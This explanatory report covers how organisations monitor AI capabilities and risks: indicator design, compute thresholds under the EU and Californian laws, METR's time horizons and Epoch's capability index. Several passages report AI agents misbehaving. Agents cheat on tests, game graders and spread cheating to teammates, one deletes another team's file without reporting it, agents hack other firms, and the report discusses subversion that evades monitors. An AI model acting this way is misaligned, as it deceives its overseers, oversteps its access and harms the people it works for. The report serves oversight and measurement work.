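# Monitoring AI Development Over Time: How Organisations Track Capabilities and Risks, and Whether It Works

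## What monitoring AI development involves and who does it

Monitoring AI development means measuring the same things about AI systems repeatedly, so that someone can see change and act on it. A government institute may test how well each new model breaks into computer networks, while a hospital may count how often its scan-reading software disagrees with radiologists. Both count as monitoring if the organisation repeats the measurement with a method consistent enough that differences between results come from the technology and not from the test.

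*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is continuing that measurement over time. An evaluation is a test of what one model can do, or tends to do, at one moment, and a monitoring programme combines many evaluations over time. An audit is an independent check of a system, or of an organisation's claims about it, and may happen only once.

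In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial vision systems from several companies and found that they performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark class both projects as periodic audits. They wanted governments to add continuous testing, because suppliers keep updating AI systems with new data, and a system that passes a test may fail it a few months later.

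### The monitoring cycle

A working monitoring programme repeats six steps: define an indicator, measure it, compare the result with a threshold, decide how to respond, act, and review the indicator. An indicator is a quantity, measured from a set source on a set schedule, that represents something an overseer cares about. A threshold is a value, set in advance, at which some action is required.

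The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a figure for how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, for example. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use and cut it off. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it privately. The lag is therefore roughly how long defenders have before attackers can use an equally capable model without being monitored.

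Suppose a national cyber-defence agency adopts this lag as an indicator. It first defines the lag in writing as the number of months between the release of a closed frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well on a fixed set of hacking tasks. The agency will measure the lag every quarter.

The AI Security Institute measures how long defenders have between the release of a closed model and the release of an open equivalent. Through most of 2025, it found a lag of 6 to 10 months. For two more recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it found a lag of 4 to 7 months.

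The agency has set its threshold at six months because hospitals and utilities need about that long to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. The reading is a range that includes the threshold, which is a common difficulty, so the agency needs a written rule, set beforehand, for which end to use. If it fears being late more than wasting effort, it will use the low end of four months, which is below the threshold.

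Someone with authority now has to decide whether to act. Two models and one set of tasks are weak evidence, so the agency could reasonably order a second test. It could also conclude that waiting would do more harm than a false alarm. In that case, it would tell hospitals and utilities to start repairs on the day a strong closed model appears, and pay for extra staff to cut the time needed from six months to four. Without a threshold and a person obliged to decide, the agency would have no duty to respond to its chart.

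Last, the agency reviews the indicator itself. The agency counts the lag from release dates, so the lag will shrink if developers begin to hold their strongest models back for several months before release, even if open models improve no faster than before. The agency might therefore keep the lag and add a second indicator, the best open model's score on the hacking tasks, before the next quarter's reading.

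### Who monitors, and what each can see

Developers have the most information about AI development because they have access to models before release, including some they never release, as well as training records and logs of what their systems do. OpenAI and Anthropic also run systems that monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) working inside the company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has attacked both companies' monitoring systems to look for gaps. The drawback of relying on developers is that they are judging their own products and have a financial interest in the result.

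Outside evaluators such as METR depend on the access developers give them. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure use. This cooperation can extend well beyond the public product. In October 2026, for example, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic. The terms of access vary between engagements and limit what outside evaluators can establish.

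Government institutes often test models before release, mostly by agreement with the developers. The American institute was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased leading models, and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a model is able to do, including tasks the safeguards would normally block. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

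Access to models that depends on agreement can end when the agreement does. The US administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and dropped the request only in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, the institute's early access to American models depended on a US government decision.

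Regulators can compel. The strongest example is the AI Office of the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of rising severity:

- The office can require documents, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
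- It can evaluate a model directly, or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, it may do this when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risk, and it may ask for access as deep as the source code.
- It can order a provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, this gives the office more power than any institute that relies on voluntary cooperation, but two things limit that power in practice. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so the office may have no authority over some of the internal models that developers watch most closely. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is also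 small. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Deployers, the companies and public bodies that use AI, see their staff's requests, the AI's answers, errors and complaints in more detail than the regulator does. They usually know little about how the developer trained the model or what went wrong for other customers. EU law narrows this gap slightly for companies that build products on someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), model providers must document certain information for these companies, and the AI Office has opened a dedicated channel for them to report suspected breaches by the provider.

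### Two meanings of "standard"

People in this field use the word "standard" for two things, which causes a lot of confusion. One is a technical test or limit. In car safety, for example, US government researchers crash cars carrying test dummies into walls, publish the data and set national vehicle safety standards. A technical standard for AI would likewise specify a test and, usually, a pass mark.

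The other is a management-system standard, which sets out how an organisation must run a process but lets it choose the technical results to aim for, including any numerical targets. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it must decide what to monitor, how and when, keep evidence of the results, and correct what goes wrong.

A management-system standard requires someone to carry out the steps of the monitoring cycle and keep records of them, while a technical standard specifies the test to use for measurement and the value of the threshold. A company that follows its own process can therefore hold a management-system certificate and still sell a model that would fail a strict technical limit.

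Technical standards for AI have been slow to develop. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark found no accepted approach to assessing the impact of AI systems, and they warned that without active government involvement industry could end up assessing its own systems. The shortage of standards was still affecting the law in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Christoph explains that the delay was conditional on whether harmonised standards were ready. Companies can follow these European standards to show that they comply with the law.

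### The 2021 proposal and what governments have built

Jess Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic when they wrote their proposal. They argued that AI kept taking governments by surprise, with face recognition and deepfakes as recent examples, and that convening a panel of experts each time was too slow. They wanted governments to have figures on AI comparable to the inflation figures they use to steer the economy and the traffic counts they use to plan roads. These would cover both the systems already in use and the progress of research. Governments would set the objectives and keep control of the core datasets, even if universities or contractors did part of the work.

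They suggested starting small, for instance with a national record of harms from AI, or a count of who controls the talent, data and computing power that go into it. They proposed that governments test what was on the market, without seeking more information from companies than a standard customer could expect to get.

Governments have gone well beyond the 2021 proposal by gaining a view of unreleased models, which the proposal expressly left out. This view comes from the American agreements, the European powers of compulsion and the UK's institute, founded in November 2023. The institute tests systems both before and after deployment, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a regular flow of findings to developers and national security agencies. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had evaluated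 more than 30 leading models by December 2025, when that first public overview appeared. Until then it had shared results mainly inside government and with the companies.

The EU is also using its powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), though lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. In November the office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory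 forum, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Keeping that review up to date would achieve much of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed.

Monitoring of systems in everyday use has developed more slowly. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

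Public reporting has declined in the United States. The American institute, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The British institute was still publishing test results in late October. An American platform that NIST unveiled in July does come close to the original idea. It grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

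Whittlestone and Clark thought the most likely failure was a measurement body with no real connection to policy. The worry about the American institute is nearly the opposite. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's leaders to report there informally, and critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the institute prominence and money. Both views are guesses, and outsiders have little way to tell which is right while the institute publishes nothing.

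## Choosing what to track

The easiest way to choose an indicator is to start from a decision it could inform. A regulator that could restrict AI agents in hospitals, for example, should ask what it would need to know before doing so, and how many months in advance. An indicator is not worth tracking if no reading would change what anyone does.

Most things an organisation could track fall into five groups, which form a causal chain. Suppose a regulator is worried about AI agents that delete company data. Developers buy chips and train a larger model (inputs). The model can work for hours with administrator privileges (capabilities). Sometimes it takes shortcuts that break its instructions (behaviour). Companies give it access to their systems (use), and some of them lose data (harm).

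Leading indicators, such as the size of training runs, change before harm appears. The earliest ones give the most warning but are the weakest evidence of harm, since a huge training run may produce a model that never hurts anyone. Counts of lost data measure harm directly, but they come too late to prevent it. An overseer needs at least one leading indicator to have time to prepare, and at least one measure of harm to check whether the early warnings were accurate.

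### Inputs: training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format much like scientific notation. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, while the laws refer to the total number of FLOP.

Two facts about a standard language model are enough to estimate the total:

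training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active part counts.)

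The hardware gives a second estimate. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of capacity, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would finish this training run in about 52 days.

Two laws use the figure to decide which models need closer oversight. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The example model's training compute is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of California's.

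Both laws are in force, though *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California was still making choices about implementation in November 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) lists New York and Illinois as also having enacted frontier AI laws. The state laws look less secure than the European one, because in June two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

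Lawmakers like compute as a measure because it is cheap to check, requiring no laboratory, test questions or access to the model. Developers already watch the figure closely to control costs, and large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. A developer therefore knows before training starts roughly how much compute a model will take, and no capability test can provide information that early. However, the public may never learn the figure. Many leading companies stopped disclosing it in 2024, though the AI Act requires some disclosure.

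A compute threshold goes out of date as better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the compute needed for a given benchmark score halves every year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 10²⁵ after 3.3 years, or after 2.1 years if the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year. A regulator cannot easily correct for this with a single factor, because some improvements matter more at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

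A second problem is that training compute does not measure the computation a model uses at run time. After training, a developer or customer can get better answers by letting the model work longer on each question. The example model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for every token it produces, so a million tokens of reasoning take a thousand times as much computation as a thousand-token answer. The model may solve problems with the extra computation that it would otherwise fail, but its training compute and legal status stay the same.

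A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies, because as computing gets cheaper, more of them will cross it without being anywhere near the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks made this complaint in October 2026 about another draft federal bill, which would class models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks has a point about startups, but raising the threshold would exempt more of the small, efficient models that better algorithms make possible. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test first than for judging how dangerous they are. The EU law allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

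Spending and chip counts are rougher measures of the same input. Listed companies report capital spending every quarter, but the totals include spending unrelated to AI, and a new data centre may take a year or more to produce a trained model. Chip sales show who could train a large model, though buyers may use the chips to serve customers instead.

### Capabilities and behaviour

METR's time horizon is a widely used capability indicator. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate. METR can calculate it only after getting access to the model and testing it. The figure is least reliable for the strongest models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives that model's time horizon as either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

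Cheating is worth tracking for its own sake. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a cheating benchmark. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

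Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The published results for 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These can't be percentages of scenarios, as Faisal describes them, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario.

The average can also mislead. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same 4% average as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model is much more dangerous to a company whose work resembles that one scenario, so the company should look at the result for each scenario as well as the average.

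Delay is a smaller problem here than with most indicators. When the tracker opened on 1 December, it already had results for a model dated 18 November. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but overseers who rely on the ranking should know that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to search the records of its hacking tests for actions that break the rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of the tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure is not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definition of cheating differ. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats its rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases. Even so, AISI found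 no clear trend between cheating and capability, which is a good reason to measure behaviour separately, since an overseer cannot infer it from how capable a model is.

Both measures test agents on their own, while companies increasingly run them in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs agents in teams should therefore not assume that an agent with a low score when tested alone will behave the same way in a team.

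### Use and harm

How much an AI system's bad habit matters depends on how people use the system. One indicator of use is the share of software developers who use AI tools every day. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, that put this share at 47%. An annual survey can be more than a year out of date by the time the next one appears. Daily use is also a poor guide to how much developers depend on AI, because a developer who asks a chatbot one question a day counts the same as one who lets an agent rewrite a payment system overnight.

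Company figures on AI use can also leave out what the AI is used for. Alphabet says that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but that half could be routine tests or could include the most important code. A regulator concerned about data loss would learn more from the number of companies that let AI agents change live systems without approval. Whittlestone and Clark suggested in 2021 that governments track AI use by task and by sector, which would come closer to what such a regulator needs.

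Overseers can track harm by counting incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public websites, sorted by an AI classifier. It rates 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come from sites where programmers complain, so a patient harmed by a hospital's software would probably not appear in them.

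The count also doesn't adjust for how much work agents do. If agents do twice as many tasks next year and reports rise by half, reports per task will have fallen by a quarter, but a chart of the raw count would make the problem look worse.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

The five groups mostly concern models that developers sell. Developers also use AI to build their next models, which could speed up progress and leave human reviewers unable to keep up. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking this. They are especially concerned with what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

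One of their metrics is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

A laboratory that spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. The share should rise if AI takes over work from people. Finance departments already hold the data, so the share is one of the easiest metrics to collect, but it is hard to interpret. If the price of compute halved and nothing else changed, the share would fall to 60%, even though machines were doing as much of the work as before. A single larger training run could push the share up without any automation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also checking where the compute goes. Automation is a more likely explanation if AI agents inside the company are using a growing amount of compute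 relative to customers.

How researchers spend their time is more direct evidence. Software on each researcher's computer would classify what is on the screen, and the company would report the percentage of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI agents and checking their work would be strong evidence of automation. The same data would show how many hours people spend on oversight, but not how carefully they check. Staff may also reasonably object to having their screens watched.

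The third metric is the number and severity of subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or hiding a mistake. Companies would also record how they caught each incident and whether it looked deliberate or like a misunderstood instruction. A rising count would mean the research needs more oversight.

A rise in reported incidents could also mean that the company has become better at detecting them. Suppose agents attempt to subvert their work 100 times a year. A monitoring system that catches 10% of attempts reports 10 incidents, and one that catches 30% reports 30. Another proposed metric helps correct for this difference. The company tells an AI system to subvert the work in a controlled experiment and measures how often its monitoring catches the attempt. Dividing the 30 incidents by the 30% detection rate then gives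 the actual total of 100. This calculation assumes that monitoring catches spontaneous attempts as often as staged ones, which may be too optimistic if a model hides its own schemes more carefully.

Developers hold nearly all of this data. They might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and they have commercial reasons to keep the figures secret. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of capital share, compute use and subversion incidents, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers and some compute use from public information, but they cannot count subversion attempts inside a company.

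Many of the metrics are also lagging, because they measure automation that has already happened. A laboratory might automate almost every task and still progress at a human pace because people have to choose the direction of research. If AI then took over that last task, progress could accelerate sharply while the metrics barely moved.

### A complete indicator sheet

An overseer should write down each indicator in enough detail for a new employee to take over the measurement without changing it. For example, a software company might have AI agents that complete 400 maintenance tasks a month and staff who can find and repair about 20 botched tasks a month, or 5% of the total. The company uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark.

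| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of test runs in which the model behind the company's agents cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios of Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark; record the versions of the model and the benchmark |
| Unit | Percent of runs |
| Source | Gray Swan's public tracker |
| Frequency | Every quarter, and before any change of model |
| Owner | Head of software engineering, with a named deputy |
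| Uncertainty | Confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, plus an unknown error because the company's tasks differ from the test |
| Threshold | Upper end of the interval above 5% |
| Action | Within a week, start reviewing enough tasks before they take effect to keep expected unreviewed cheating at 20 tasks a month or fewer |

The company would expect about 16 cheated tasks a month at a rate of 4.1%, which its staff could handle, but about 31 at 7.8%, which would be too many. Because 7.8% is the upper end of the interval and is above 5%, the head of engineering has to act. To keep the expected number of cheated tasks that get through to 20 at that rate, the company can leave at most about 256 tasks unreviewed (20 / 0.078). Staff must therefore review at least 144 of the 400, assuming that they notice every case of cheating in the tasks they review.

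If the company picks those 144 tasks at random, it will also get a cheating rate for its own work. After a few months that rate will be better evidence than Gray Swan's figure, and the company can rewrite the sheet to use it.

### Few stable indicators or many current ones

An indicator that stays the same for years makes trends easy to see, but it may come to measure something that no longer matters. Chan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on all of Anthropic's hacking evaluations that they could not measure further improvement. Replacing tests often keeps them relevant but breaks the trend, because nobody can tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test.

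A long list also produces more false alarms. Suppose each indicator has a 5% chance per quarter of crossing its threshold by accident, independently of the others. With five indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm per quarter is 23%. With 40, it is 87%. Staff who get a false alarm almost every quarter will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

A sensible compromise is to keep a small core of indicators fixed for several years and add a larger group that the overseer reviews every few months. Only the core would trigger action automatically. When people stop buying one product and start buying another, statisticians who measure inflation change the basket of goods and link the old and new price series. An AI overseer can do the same by running an old test and its replacement on the same models for a few quarters before dropping the old one.

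### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Compute thresholds are vulnerable to this. A developer that wants to avoid California's law could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use more compute at run time instead. The model might be just as capable, but it would not be counted as a frontier model.

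Public rankings create a similar temptation, because a developer could train a model to do well on the test without making it behave better elsewhere. Gray Swan reduces this risk by keeping its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Models can also distort a measure without the developer intending it. In its own tests, CAISI found agents looking up solutions and gaming the software that graded them.

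Self-reported figures are the easiest to distort. If a regulator punishes companies for a high number of subversion incidents, a company can most easily improve its record by monitoring less. The regulator would do better to penalise companies for failing to report incidents, and to ask for the detection rate alongside the count. A company that cut back its monitoring would then have to report a lower detection rate or falsify it.

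## Measuring capability growth across model generations

A single test can rarely measure progress across model generations for more than a few years. Current models get nearly everything right on tests from 2019, and models from 2019 would score close to zero on today's tests. Plotting both on one trend line requires a scale that extends beyond any single test. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The research group Epoch AI works out the difficulty of tests from the scores of the models that take them.

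### METR's time horizon

METR first collects tasks that take people very different amounts of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, nearly all from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

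METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. In the 2025 study, they made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

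Next, METR connects the model to a set of software tools and lets it try each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 2025 study used about eight attempts. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure. Reviewers then look for cheating and change the marks where they find it. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

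The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and b are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b measures how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

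For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.41, the curve predicts a 69% chance of success on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task, 40% on a 24-hour task and 31% on a 48-hour task. The chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is just the point where it passes 50%.

Many users need more than a coin flip, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore the task length at which b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = 1.386, which rearranges to:

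80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

For the example model, 1.386/0.41 is about 3.4, so the 80% horizon is 3.4 halvings below 12 hours, or about 70 minutes. If the slope were 0.6 and the 50% horizon were still 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be nearly two and a half hours. Two models with equal 50% horizons can therefore differ a lot in how much work a company can safely give them. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with about ten times shorter for the example model.

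The same formula would put the example model's 99% horizon at 18 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it depends on the shape of the curve far from most of the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the length of time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near a model's 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company can test a model on its own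 recurring tasks to find out which ones it reliably gets right, which the horizon alone doesn't show.

The figure also depends on whose time METR counts. The professionals it times average about five years' experience but, like new contractors, have never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repair jobs on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon would be about 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the code well.

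### How fast the horizon is growing

If growth is exponential, two horizons and the dates of the models are enough to calculate the doubling time:

doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes. Anthropic released them 273 days apart, in February and November 2025. The horizon grew by a factor of 5.3, which is 2.4 doublings, so the doubling time is about 113 days.

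If the calculation starts instead with OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 and has a horizon of 121 minutes, the doubling time is 158 days. Because two points give such unstable results, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of many leading models.

| Models covered | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original, 170 tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
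| 2019 to 2025 | January 2026, 228 tasks, with original estimates for models before 2023 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | January 2026 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | January 2026 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The first row is the source of the seven-month doubling time that people still quote, but growth has been much faster since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up comes from changes to METR's task set. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then measured 14 models again. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

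METR's repeat measurements help separate real growth from the effect of changing the tasks. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period but 109 days from 2024 onward, so the new tasks can't explain all of the speed-up.

Equal multiples of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems than shorter ones. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

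This probably made progress look too fast while models were crossing that easy stretch. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. But the easy stretch cannot explain why the 113-day doubling time calculated above is so much shorter than seven months, because that calculation starts at an hour, beyond the easy stretch.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, which hardly changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.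 The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to better professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choices in the analysis.

METR published its latest results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. This is slower than the January figure for models since 2024, but the tasks changed again in between, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

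The new suite includes some tasks that a program can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer has checked, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction. The trend line therefore describes the kind of work where models improve fastest.

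### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is expensive, and it limits METR to a few hundred tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human times at all. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

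C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, while Epoch AI has to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

It can do this because the benchmarks overlap. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1, and three models:

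- An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark. If its capability is 130, the difficulty of the easy benchmark must also be 130.
- A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 150. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 150.
- A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which gives it a capability of 160.

The old and new models never took the same test, but comparing each with the middle model puts them 30 points apart. With real data, the slopes are also unknown and the scores don't fit together perfectly. Epoch AI therefore estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, looking for the combinations that make the observed scores most plausible. For each model, it publishes the average of the plausible values and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical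 model is right.

The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the ranges for all other models are relative to those two.

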